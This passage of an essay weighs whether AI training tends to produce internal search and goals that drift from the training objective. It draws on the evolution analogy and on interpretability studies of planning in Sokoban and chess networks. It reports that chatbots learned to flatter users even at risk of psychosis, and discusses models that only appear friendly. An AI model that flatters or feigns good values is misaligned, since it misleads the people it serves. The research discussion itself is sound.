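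Pope attributed the jump in human capabilities to people teaching one another, which allowed some of what they learned to accumulate across generations. Without teaching, each animal starts nearly afresh, and almost everything it learns during its life is lost when it dies. Only a slight change in the mix of genes carries over. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Pope calculated that even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survived in culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

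He argued that AI training has no comparable reserve waiting for release. Developers do not train a network for billions of steps, delete it, and then make one small change to the recipe. They put most of their computing into one large training run, which shapes the final system directly, and they keep the result. To repeat the human jump for the same reasons, they would have to do three things:

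- deliberately create an inner learner whose own objective made no mention of human values
- give it about a billion times as much optimisation power as the outer process
- let it run without supervision

Pope compared this to a car company that fits landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers can learn nothing from its cars exploding. He also described an experiment in teaching networks to learn, in which the inner process used only 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one. Researchers later removed almost all of the inner process and got about the same performance.

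Pope's conclusion about sudden jumps does not settle whether networks search. He used "inner optimiser" to mean the brain's learning process, not the planning that a person does after learning. A network could plan without learning anything new and without any jump in its abilities. His explanation of why evolution needed an inner process is the part of his case that applies to this question. An organism that starts with very little knowledge cannot rely on stored answers, so its genome must give it a way to find answers. A trained network starts a task with many answers already in its parameters. Byrnes had made the related point in 2021 that the more a network knows at the start of a task, the less it gains by learning during it.

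This makes a learned learning algorithm less likely in AI than in animals. It also makes internal search less likely, but less so, because knowledge does not remove the need to plan. Chess masters who have memorised their openings still must search once the game leaves the positions they know.

Byrnes thinks Pope's explanation of the jump in human capabilities is incomplete. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he argues that progress requires people to generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them, but that Pope concentrated on generating ideas and passing them on. Mathematicians with only pens and paper can discover new mathematics because they can tell which ideas make sense. Selecting among ideas is close to internal search. If Byrnes is right, the jump happened partly because people could search well, and culture multiplied the benefits.

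### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, answered that Pope had demanded too close a match. He argued that it makes no difference whether developers create an inner optimiser deliberately or by accident, that the inner optimiser only has to be better than the outer process at whatever matters, not a billion times as powerful, and that supervision only has to be inadequate, not absent. On the landmines, he said that if such a company had come to dominate the market, this would be valuable information about whether to trust companies to build safe things.

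Mowshowitz also thought that evolution provides some evidence about AI. If people had developed gradually over millions of years and had consciously tried to spread their genes, he thought it would be crazy not to change one's expectations about AI, so what actually happened must also be evidence.

Pope replied that he had meant his three conditions to cover only a jump with the same causes as the human one, not every way AI might go wrong. He considered Mowshowitz's alternative history almost impossible, given how evolution works. He also saw nothing strange in one set of facts having no bearing on another, just as nobody can learn about North Korea's nuclear programme from the dust on his pillow.

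Mowshowitz is right that an observation is evidence for a hypothesis unless it was equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true. Pope answers that the human jump was equally likely, because evolution's peculiar arrangement would have caused it whether or not other outer searches tend to cause one. They therefore disagree about a probability, and citing the human case again cannot resolve that. Mowshowitz's position is easier to defend for internal search, which needs none of Pope's three conditions. For example, a closely supervised network could compare several options on its way to an answer.

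A later reader of Pope's essay suggested that AI has since come closer to meeting the conditions. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so many inner steps can come between one training update and the next. Another reader replied that two differences remain. Training can adjust a model in response to the contents of its chain of thought, but evolution cannot write an animal's experiences into its genome. A model also doesn't reset after each chain, so it keeps what it already knows about human values.

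The numbers also differ greatly, as Pope's human generation contains 1.2 billion updates, 24,000 times the number of tokens in a 50,000-token chain. But the suggestion is more convincing for internal search than for a sudden jump. A chain of thought provides the time and working memory that a single forward pass lacks, and a reward for the final answer lets the model reach it in any way that works. Whether reasoning models use that freedom to compare plans has to be tested experimentally.

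### Evolution as a model of AI development

In a 2021 essay, Byrnes questioned whether people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, through anything like evolution. He defined the analogy by three features: an outer algorithm searches for an inner one, the outer algorithm does most of the design, and the inner algorithm is the finished AGI, able to work things out without further help from the outer one. He thought two of the three might well occur together, but not all three.

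Byrnes expected people to design the learning algorithm themselves, as they had designed every successful one before it, partly because automated search suits some kinds of design better than others. It works well for an image classifier, which runs quickly and has to capture countless details of how trucks and other things look. It is less suited to a learning algorithm, which can take weeks to run and relies on a few general principles. If each trial of a candidate took months, an outer search would also get too little information to produce a good algorithm from scratch.

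He also argued that learned search would probably be inefficient. Suppose a network needs to sort a list, but its designers didn't know this. Training might find a way to sort using the network's matrix multiplications, but it would run far more slowly than ordinary sorting code. Similarly, a tree search that gradient descent assembled inside a network would probably be much slower than one a programmer wrote, so a project that could see the need for search would do better to build it in.

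Byrnes admitted that his argument was weakest against the possibility that training would supply both a large store of knowledge and the ability to extend it. He thought GPT-3, the leading language model at the time, had at least part of this, but he doubted that its successors would lead to AGI. Developers have since taken language models a long way in that direction. Even if Byrnes's forecast is correct, it does not imply that AGI would lack internal search. He expected a brain-like AGI to build a model of the world and act with foresight. He disputed only that an outer search would produce the machinery for this without the programmers understanding it.

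### A brain learning within one lifetime

Byrnes offers another biological analogy, comparing the human genome to the code that programmers write for training an AI, a person's learning to the training run, and an adult's thinking to the trained system. Evolution has no essential place in this analogy, because engineers write the code themselves. At most, it resembles an automated search over a few settings, such as the number of layers. In his 2025 essay he replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who gives people a learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, then leaves them alone for 100,000 years.

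Pope defended a similar comparison in 2022 when writing about how values form. He argued that gradient descent changes an AI's thinking directly, as learning changes a person's, while evolution can influence thinking only through genes. Brains and large networks also both have vast numbers of adjustable connections. Researchers can observe billions of people and experiment on learning today, whereas the human species evolved only once, long ago. As evidence about how values form, he gave human learning about 60% of the weight and evolution about 4%, though he later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

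Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, lists some ways in which deep learning differs from human learning. Deep learning separates training from use, but people seem to have no such division. Developers train models on several orders of magnitude more text than a person with similar command of language ever sees. People can also pick up a skill from an explanation or a few examples. If gradient descent is more like evolution, as Buckman's title states, the best counterpart of human learning may be how a trained model uses new information in its prompt. Training would again have two levels, an outer process that shapes a system and an inner one that learns.

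The analogy between learning in a human lifetime and AI training is weaker evidence about internal search than its billions of cases suggest. Children do learn to plan, so a learning process can produce a system that searches. But every child also inherits a brain that evolution shaped. If the genome supplies circuits that make planning easy, children's success doesn't show whether gradient descent will produce search in a transformer that starts from random parameters. Counting more children does not help, because they all share the same inheritance. The analogy would be much stronger if researchers could show that people learn to search using general-purpose circuits, without any specialised for planning.

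### How much one case can prove

Some invented numbers show how much the human case could support the claim that outer searches for competence usually produce internal search. Suppose that someone thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. Suppose also that evolution had a 0.8 chance of producing planners if the claim is true, and a 0.2 chance if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the claim after seeing that people plan is

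(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

This calculation treats evolution as fully comparable with AI training. Suppose instead that there is only a one-in-four chance that it is comparable, and that if it isn't, the chance of planners was 0.2 whether or not the claim is true. If the claim is true, the overall chance of planners is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2, which is 0.35. If it is false, the chance is still 0.2. The probability of the claim then rises only from 0.50 to about 0.64, and it would end lower if it had started lower.

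| Chance that evolution is comparable | Chance of planners if the claim is true | Chance of planners if it is false | Probability of the claim, starting at 0.5 | Probability of the claim, starting at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 1/4 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The result also depends on how likely evolution was to produce planners if it is not comparable to AI training. An argument like Pope's suggests a likelihood much higher than 0.2, because the bottleneck and the short lives of animals might have led to planners for reasons that do not apply to AI. The higher this likelihood is, the less the human case adds. If it is 0.8, with comparability still at one in four, the probability rises only from 0.50 to 0.55.

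A single run of evolution also cannot show how much the results vary, or whether the one we got was typical or lucky. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a second run, starting from around the jellyfish stage, would almost certainly turn out differently. They were writing about human values, but the same uncertainty applies to planning.

A selection effect weakens the evidence further. Only beings that plan and reflect can ask whether evolution tends to produce planners. Given that someone is asking, the chance that their own species plans is 1 whether or not evolution has this tendency, so the fact that it plans leaves the probability of the claim at 0.50. One could object that if the claim were true, planners who could ask the question would be more common, and the existence of even one such species would therefore count in its favour. Philosophers disagree about whether to reason this way.

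The selection effect does not apply to other species in the same way, because humans could ask the question even if ravens did not plan. The ancestors of ravens and humans separated more than 300 million years ago. Good evidence of planning in several distant lineages would therefore support the claim better than the human case does, but learned associations could also explain the results of the experiments on ravens. The selection effect also does not weaken the existence proof, which needs only one case, however unlikely.

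### Whether the analogy is still needed

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (peralice, 2026), an essay on LessWrong, argues that the analogy between evolution and AI training is no longer useful. It grants that past wars might help someone estimate the casualties of the next war, but says it would be absurd to estimate those of the war between Russia and Ukraine this way, because even poor evidence about that war is better than an average over others. Similarly, the essay grants that a comparison with evolution may have been a reasonable part of a best guess about AI in 2005, but researchers have since trained many AI systems and tested how they behave in unfamiliar conditions. In 2015, the author expected that any AI capable of remotely intelligent behaviour would have goals that were easy to observe, but changed their mind when chatbots could hold an intelligent conversation while showing few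 signs of having goals.

One commenter replied that evolution is only one piece of evidence for the argument, though perhaps the central example. The underlying argument is that training a system with many adjustable parts until it scores well does not reveal how it achieves the score, so without further study nobody can be confident of what it will do in new conditions. This argument does not depend on evolution, so differences between evolution and training cannot refute it.

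But the remaining argument is also weaker. Not knowing how a network works is no reason to expect a search inside it rather than a large set of heuristics. Anyone who relies on this argument alone can still say that training might produce internal search, but needs other evidence to say that it tends to.

The comparison with war also has a limit. Much of the concern about internal optimisation is about systems nobody has trained yet, and today's networks are only earlier cases of these, like past wars. Today's networks are still much closer to future systems than early humans are, because future systems will probably share more of their training methods and architecture. Researchers can also examine the networks' internal activity, change it, and see how their behaviour changes.

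## Human goals and genetic fitness

Writers on AI also use evolution to argue that an internal optimiser will pursue something other than what the outer process selected it for. Natural selection favours whatever raises inclusive genetic fitness, a measure of how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Yet people use contraception, eat sweets that harm their health, and have no innate wish to spread their genes. If training works the same way, an AI that scores well on its developers' objective may pursue a different goal.

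### The standard case

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined beings who cared only about genetic fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce and eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food. Women past childbearing age would look after their grandchildren until they consumed more than they contributed, then kill themselves. Real people are not like this. Hubinger and colleagues likewise wrote in 2019 that humans tend not to place explicit value on how common their alleles are. People who pursue their own aims in new ways can therefore do very badly by the standard of genetic fitness, for example by deciding not to have children.

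Yudkowsky and Soares make this a central argument of their 2025 book, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". The economist Robin Hanson, in his review *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases them as saying that nobody could easily have predicted ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception from what natural selection favoured. Sucralose, for example, tastes sweet but provides almost none of the energy that made a sweet tooth useful.

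*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, explains how such mismatches arise. A squirrel that stored nuts because it planned to survive the winter and mate in spring would need to understand how winter, food and mating are connected. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive winters long before any brain could make such a plan, so selection favoured a simple urge to hide nuts. Similarly, in humans, genes that linked sweetness to an existing reward system were much more likely to arise than genes that supplied a concept of nutrition, knowledge of which foods were nutritious, and a desire to eat them. Sweetness was a good enough proxy for nutrition until people could manufacture sweets.

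Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar has happened in chatbots. Training often rewarded language models for flattering users, and the models seem to have acquired an urge to flatter that persists even when a user is at risk of psychosis. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what people pursued and what benefited them grew large once technology improved.

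Soares had defended the claim about humans in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). Many people care deeply about having children, he wrote, but few would think almost everything of value had been lost if their children moved into silicon bodies and no longer had genomes. Fewer still would agree to die so that their atoms could be made into a machine for spreading their genes. A commenter noted that evolutionary psychologists had reached a similar view by the late 1980s. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rejected the idea that animals make decisions by maximising fitness, and proposed that they have separate adaptations for dealing with things like food, mates and kin.

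Soares distinguished this claim from a more controversial one, that the future would not be particularly good if an AI cared about goodness only in the way people care about fitness. Most disputes about the analogy are about this second claim.

### Whether evolution has a fixed target

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, objects that evolution never selected for fitness. He gives the example of a breeder who wants light-coloured moths. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a "light" allele, 48 have one and 16 have none. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three-quarters of the second and half of the third. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the next generation gets 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones. That is 45 for every light copy in the original population and 32.5 for every dark one. These two numbers are the alleles' fitnesses, but it would be odd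 to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness, because he was selecting for lightness and fitness measures how strongly he did so.

In nature, the traits that selection favours also keep changing. Dark peppered moths became common in England when soot blackened the cities, and light ones became common again when the air became cleaner. Selection can even reduce a population's average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water, so trees replace bushes. But once every plant has to maintain a trunk, each produces less fruit than the bushes did.

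Sotala concludes that people's goals should be compared with the particular traits that selection favoured, and that by this measure little has changed. Selection gave people many desires, including desires for sex, children, status and art, and they still pursue all of them. Wanting sex was never enough to leave descendants, because a baby dies unless someone wants to look after it. People also limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by killing or neglecting infants, and foragers tended to have fewer children than farmers. In a 2022 survey he cites, 78% of people either had children or wanted them. He takes this as weak evidence that an AI trained to care about human values would keep caring about them as it became more capable.

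One commenter agreed that calling fitness "the objective" was sloppy shorthand, but thought the lesson still held. Some drives, such as the one behind blinking, more or less specify the behaviour, while others, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, leave people to work out what to do. When circumstances change, these abstract drives can lead to behaviour that selection never had a chance to favour or discourage. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but people with the same drives eventually eradicated smallpox. This argument doesn't need a single, fixed objective, but it does need something like internal search. A squirrel's urge to hide nuts can misfire, but only a creature that works out new ways to satisfy its drives can produce entirely new behaviour.

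Sotala accepted that behaviour could drift in this way but rejected the stronger claim that the human record predicts a catastrophic change. He wrote that ancient people would have understood why anyone would want to end a disease, and that modern readers still understand what motivates the characters in Homer.

Another commenter raised the example of sperm banks. A man can father hundreds of children by donating sperm, at little expense, but almost no one tries. Sotala answered that there were no sperm banks in the environment where humans evolved, so selection never favoured donating to them. This explains the mismatch between human goals and genetic fitness, but the mismatch remains, since people know how they could have far more descendants and would rather do other things.

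### Counting descendants

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell argues that the standard case gets the result backwards. He says humans should be judged by their genetic fitness, regardless of what they think or want, and he puts that fitness at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape. Population figures support his estimate. The United Nations estimated the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024, and conservationists put the number of wild chimpanzees at 300,000 at most, so there are at least 27,000 people for every wild chimpanzee.

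Cannell adds that if intelligence usually turned species away from reproduction, there should be traces of earlier civilisations that died out for this reason, such as the ruins of cities built by early relatives of the elephant. There are none, but one would also expect none if humans were the first species on Earth to build cities, and then there is only one example to learn from. Cannell also concedes that people would not be here to discuss the matter if their ancestors had stopped reproducing.

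His critics replied that natural selection favours alleles that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the population is large. An allele that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours will take over, as trunks did among the bushes, even if its spread reduces everyone's offspring and the species dies out as a result. By this standard people do poorly, since they often knowingly pass up chances to spread their genes. Another commenter objected that an allele could then score perfectly by shrinking a population from a million to ten, as long as all ten carried it, which most people would call an evolutionary failure.

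Fertility figures do not settle this dispute either. According to the United Nations, women had about 2.25 children on average in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990. A stable population needs about 2.1, and more than half of all countries are now below that. The UN expects the world's population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s, so humanity is still growing, as Cannell says. But people are having fewer children even though food and medicine make it easier than ever to keep them alive, which is hard to explain if they are trying to maximise their descendants.

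One of Cannell's commenters expected the decline to correct itself, because groups that have more children will make up more of each later generation. Even if that is right, selection would work over many generations by replacing people who want few children with people who want more, without changing the goals of those already alive. Similarly, AI developers would not be much reassured to know that a misaligned system's distant successors would behave better.

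Byrnes also argued that the history of life so far is equally consistent with selection for copies of DNA molecules and with selection for copies of the information they carry. If people one day uploaded their minds to computers and copied their genomes there too, they would have no copies of the molecules but might have a great many copies of the information. Past success therefore does not show which of the two measures humans have been succeeding at.

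### Traits and molecules

Peralice, who argued in 2026 that the analogy was no longer useful, also objected to what it assumes about genes. If selection rewarded copies of a molecule, animals should fill their cells with spare copies of their DNA, which would take very little energy. They don't, and human red blood cells even discard their nuclei. Selection favours the spread of inherited traits, and DNA happens to carry them. Most people want there to be future people much like themselves, so by this standard they are at least partly aligned with evolution.

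This weakens Soares's example of children without genomes. Parents who would accept silicon children may still care about passing on their traits, which is closer to what selection favours. That concern does less to explain contraception or the empty sperm banks, since a man who doesn't donate passes on both fewer traits and fewer molecules.

Peralice's other objection is more damaging to the inference about AI. Peralice considers it plainly impossible for a genome to make adults reliably care about a highly abstract goal, whatever their environment. Evolution's failure to produce such a genome is therefore very weak evidence about whether developers can instil a goal by adjusting a network directly. It would count against a plan to give an AI the right goals merely by choosing its architecture and training settings, but nobody is trying to do that.

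Selection could have brought human goals much closer to genetic fitness without instilling an abstract concept of it. One defender of the analogy suggested that a person whose only motive was to have as many grandchildren as possible would leave more descendants than people do now, and probably would have in ancestral times too. "Grandchildren" is a far simpler idea than "inclusive genetic fitness", yet comfort, status and curiosity usually matter more to people than having grandchildren. Peralice doubts that stronger reproductive drives would have helped, because people's other interests led to industry and a huge increase in population. Another commenter replied that nobody could test such a claim.

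### Whether the outcome is predictable

Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy* (2024) presents the dispute as a dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir and the optimist Simplicia. Doomimir argues that human evolution is the only known case of an outer optimiser producing general intelligence, and that fitness appears nowhere in the resulting minds' motives. Simplicia replies that he is describing evolution and farming by different standards. People say that farmers breed cows for milk, not for fitness, even though the cows farmers choose are the ones that reproduce. By the same standard, evolution selected people to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease, which are things people want to do.

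Doomimir points out that breeding can go wrong too. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of breeding less. Breeding from the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced bullies that stopped their neighbours from laying. Simplicia answers that these results surprise only people who haven't thought about what they are selecting for. She says an observer of early humans could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun.

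Simplicia also thinks training gives developers more control than evolution had. Natural selection favours whichever alleles spread, however the animal brings that about, so an animal's drives depend on accidents of its environment. Developers can specify billions of the outputs they want, which leaves less room for strange drives. Doomimir replies that good behaviour in training proves little, since early humans would also have looked as though they were pursuing fitness. They end by arguing over how closely an AI's goals would have to match human values for the future to go well. Doomimir thinks a future shaped by slightly wrong goals would be worthless, while Simplicia suspects that much of the value would survive. Human evolution cannot settle this, because it does not show how much people would lose if an AI's values were slightly wrong.

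*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, written in response to the 2025 book, also argues for the comparison with breeding, because breeders select for a particular task. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has similarly argued that people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behaviour. If the friendliest and cleverest of them kept running the breeding programme carefully, he would expect it to fail only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

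### Reviews of the 2025 book

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the book relies on the evolution analogy in place of evidence about AI. Like Pope, they think gradient descent resembles learning in a human lifetime more than evolution. Children who grow up in a culture that considers lending money at interest immoral will predictably come to think so too, so in their case you do get what you train for. But children may also inherit a readiness to absorb the values around them, which a network might not have.

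Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the differences between evolution and training could make matters worse. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they write that human ancestors had to look honest and friendly long before they were clever enough to tell when lying was safe. The genome was too small to encode a complete guide to deception, so the simplest solution was often to make people who really were honest and friendly. Gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns in a model, so it could produce a model that talks like a friend without being one. This argument makes the human case less useful for forecasting in either direction, because it implies that people's good qualities also depended on conditions that training lacks.

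The philosopher Will MacAskill objected in his review that AI developers have tools evolution lacked, such as testing a model in many different environments. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares leads, agreed about the tools but thought they were very unlikely to be enough if companies race to build superintelligence. He also said that the book's main case does not rest on evolution, which in his view illustrates only that the link between a training target and a mind's eventual goals is "complex and contingent by default".

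Bensinger then restated the argument without relying on evolution. He argued that selecting for success tends to produce minds with many competing drives, which balance out to good performance in training. He said that today's AI systems show signs of such drives, and that companies suppress the symptoms without understanding the causes. This version of the argument depends on evidence about AI systems, which is the kind Barnett and colleagues had asked for. MacAskill replied that he still saw no reason to be so confident that all present work on alignment would be insufficient.

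The blogger Bentham's Bulldog accepted that the analogy aids intuition but complained that the book mostly ignored the differences between evolution and reinforcement learning. Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, replied that Yudkowsky and Soares do give simple arguments and use the comparisons to make them vivid for newcomers. He granted that the main text does not fully explore whether the differences matter.

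### How far goals diverge

None of these objections defeats the version of the argument that says a selected agent's goals can differ from the criterion by which it was selected. Sotala and peralice both accept this version, and it shows that an AI does not necessarily want whatever its training rewarded.

The human case doesn't show how often selection produces agents that pursue something other than what they were selected for. As far as anyone knows, no animal pursues genetic fitness as such, but these cases are not independent failures of evolution. Every animal brain grew from a genome, and animals' ancestors had to survive and reproduce long before any of them could have understood what fitness was. A language model can learn what its developers want from its training text, and further training can then act directly on a network that already represents those wishes. The model may still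 not adopt them, but its failure would not be due to ignorance, as a squirrel's failure to pursue fitness is.

The human case also provides no single measure of divergence, because the result depends on how success is defined. A man with two children who could have had 200 through a sperm bank has achieved 1% of what was possible, yet he belongs to a species that outnumbers chimpanzees by at least 27,000 to one. Both figures reflect the same drives. Likewise, the flattering chatbot has gone wrong if the criterion was to help people, but it has learned what it was taught if the criterion was the approval that training rewarded. To measure divergence in an AI, researchers therefore need to fix the training criterion in advance, then test what the system pursues when that criterion and its likely proxies favour different actions.

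## What was found inside game-playing networks

Researchers can't rerun human evolution, but they can train a network, record and alter its internal activity, and see how its behaviour changes. They have done this most thoroughly with networks that play games. The clearest tests for learned planning use networks with no built-in planner, because any planning inside them must have come from training.

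Researchers mainly use two methods, probes and causal interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to extract information, such as the move after next, from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. A large probe might also compute the answer itself, so researchers keep probes small and compare them with probes trained only on the network's input or on the activity of an untrained network. A causal intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers erase, add or replace some of the activity during a run and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts.

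### A network that solves box-pushing puzzles

In Sokoban, the player moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there and can make the puzzle unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained an agent on Sokoban by reward alone, without giving it the rules or a planning procedure. The agent's network runs through its three layers three times before each move and keeps its internal state between moves. This repeated computation and memory should make internal search easier to learn.

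After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99% of new puzzles with four boxes. A large image-processing network without this repetition solved 96%, and a plainer one solved 92%. Three networks with some built-in structure for planning solved between 56% and 84%.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new layouts, learn from few examples and do better with more time to think, and their agent did all three. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that extra thinking time began to help within the first 70 million steps of training. With further training, the benefit grew on hard puzzles but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve those without the extra time.

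A large set of heuristics might produce the same behaviour, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside an agent of this design. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers that matches the eight-by-eight board. Every square therefore has 32 numbers in each layer. Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent that planned would represent two facts about each square:

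- whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction
- whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction

Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The probe for each fact used the 32 numbers for one square to score the five values, so it had only 160 weights. These probes predicted both facts far better than probes given only the board. Adding the neighbouring squares' activity helped very little, so the network seems to store its predictions about a square at the matching place in its own grid.

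Reading every square at once gives a map of arrows that shows the agent's internal prediction of where it will push each box. Bush and colleagues watched chains of arrows grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, until they joined. In some puzzles, a chain first followed a short route that was blocked, and a longer route then replaced it. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers, the maps predicted its later actions more accurately.

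To test whether the agent used these maps, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they altered the agent's route, it solved the puzzle the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Random patterns of similar strength had the same effect in 28% to 34% of cases. When they altered a box's route, the agent solved the puzzle the long way in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

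In Bush and colleagues' examples, the intervention also changed the rest of the map, which then showed a complete plan along the long route. This suggests that they did more than block the short route square by square, even though they repeated part of the intervention at every move. The timing during training also supports their reading, since the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

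### How the network builds and abandons a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. They could read the plan without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 record future paths, which is why they call them path channels. High activity at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. Some channels hold moves the agent will make soon and others hold later moves, so the network can store plans for two boxes that will cross the same square at different times.

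Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 11%. Because there are more path channels, a fairer comparison is to erase a random 37 of them, which still caused a 41% drop.

The network extends its plans with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. In a "box right" channel, one kernel copies activity to the next square on the right, which extends a path forwards from a box. Another copies it to the left, which extends a path backwards from a target. These kernels encode where a push moves a box, so they are part of a world model, although the agent learned only from reward. Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a path turn. They have smaller weights, so paths tend to continue straight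 where possible.

The whole process is visible on a 20-by-20 board that Taufeeque and colleagues designed to lead the network into a dead end:

1. One chain grows forwards from the box and another grows backwards from the target.
2. The chain from the target reaches a fork, where it can continue upwards or turn left. The kernels for going straight have larger weights, so the upward route becomes more active and suppresses the left turn.
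3. The upward route meets a wall, turns, and continues until it meets a second wall.
4. The second wall produces strong negative activity. The kernels that extend paths now carry this negative activity back along the route.
5. The upward route weakens at the fork, and the left turn becomes active. The chain grows along the new route until it joins the chain from the box, which completes the plan.

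When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activity at the second wall to be positive, the network produced a plan that went straight through the wall instead of backtracking.

The researchers also used what they had learned to improve the network. It had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, but strengthening its path-extending kernels by a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 board. They found the same kinds of kernel in four other networks they had trained separately, so the mechanism was not unique to one training run.

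### Whether the network has an objective

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their network is a mesa-optimiser, which under the 2019 definition requires both a search and an explicit objective. The evidence that the network compares options is good. On a board with two equally good routes for a box, both routes were active at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within a few steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the channels for the two directions, both routes stayed active.

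The evidence for an objective is less clear. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that activity in the path channels works like a score. Targets make it positive, obstacles make it negative, and the network generally chooses the direction with the higher activity. But this score does not match the reward. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points per step, so a 20-step route earned one point less than a 10-step route to the same target, and the path channels do not record this difference. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because paths grow a few squares at a time, so the shorter one tends to connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

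Water poured into a maze also reaches the exit by the shortest route first, without any measure of distance. Someone who thinks an objective must be a separate component that scores complete plans could therefore deny that this network has one. Barnett's test for human brains was more lenient. It required only that the information be easy to extract, and researchers can read the path channels directly. By that test the network is a mesa-optimiser, though a very narrow one, because its kernels describe how boxes move on a grid and would be no use for planning unrelated tasks such as a shopping trip.

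### Strong chess without a tree search

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network that learned from reward to estimate the value of each chess move would plausibly need an internal tree search to play well. The strongest chess programs of the time combined networks with a tree search that programmers had written.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to play chess without such a search. They took positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This gave them 15 billion examples. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict Stockfish's estimates. It reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs.

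The network needs one forward pass for every legal move, or about 30 in a typical position, although the result is often described as grandmaster chess from a single pass. A short program written by people then compares the network's estimates and picks the move with the highest one. Any further look-ahead would have to happen inside each pass.

Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that shows how much an external search still adds. The engines AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero combine a network with a tree search. The "policy network" suggests moves directly from the position, and "simulations" are steps of the external search.

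| Player | External search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

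Leela's policy network is 566 rating points weaker than the full engine. By the usual formula for chess ratings, it would score only about 4% of the points in a match between them. The network's internal computation, whatever it is, is therefore a poor substitute for the external search.

Ruoss and colleagues could rule out simple memorisation, because only about 1% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training. They found that deeper networks played better, up to about 16 layers, which would make sense if the layers carried out successive steps of a calculation. But skilled play on new positions could come from search or from very good heuristics, and they did not look inside the network to find out which.

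### Look-ahead in Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked inside Leela's policy network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that chooses a move in one forward pass. It keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the board's 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores about any one square.

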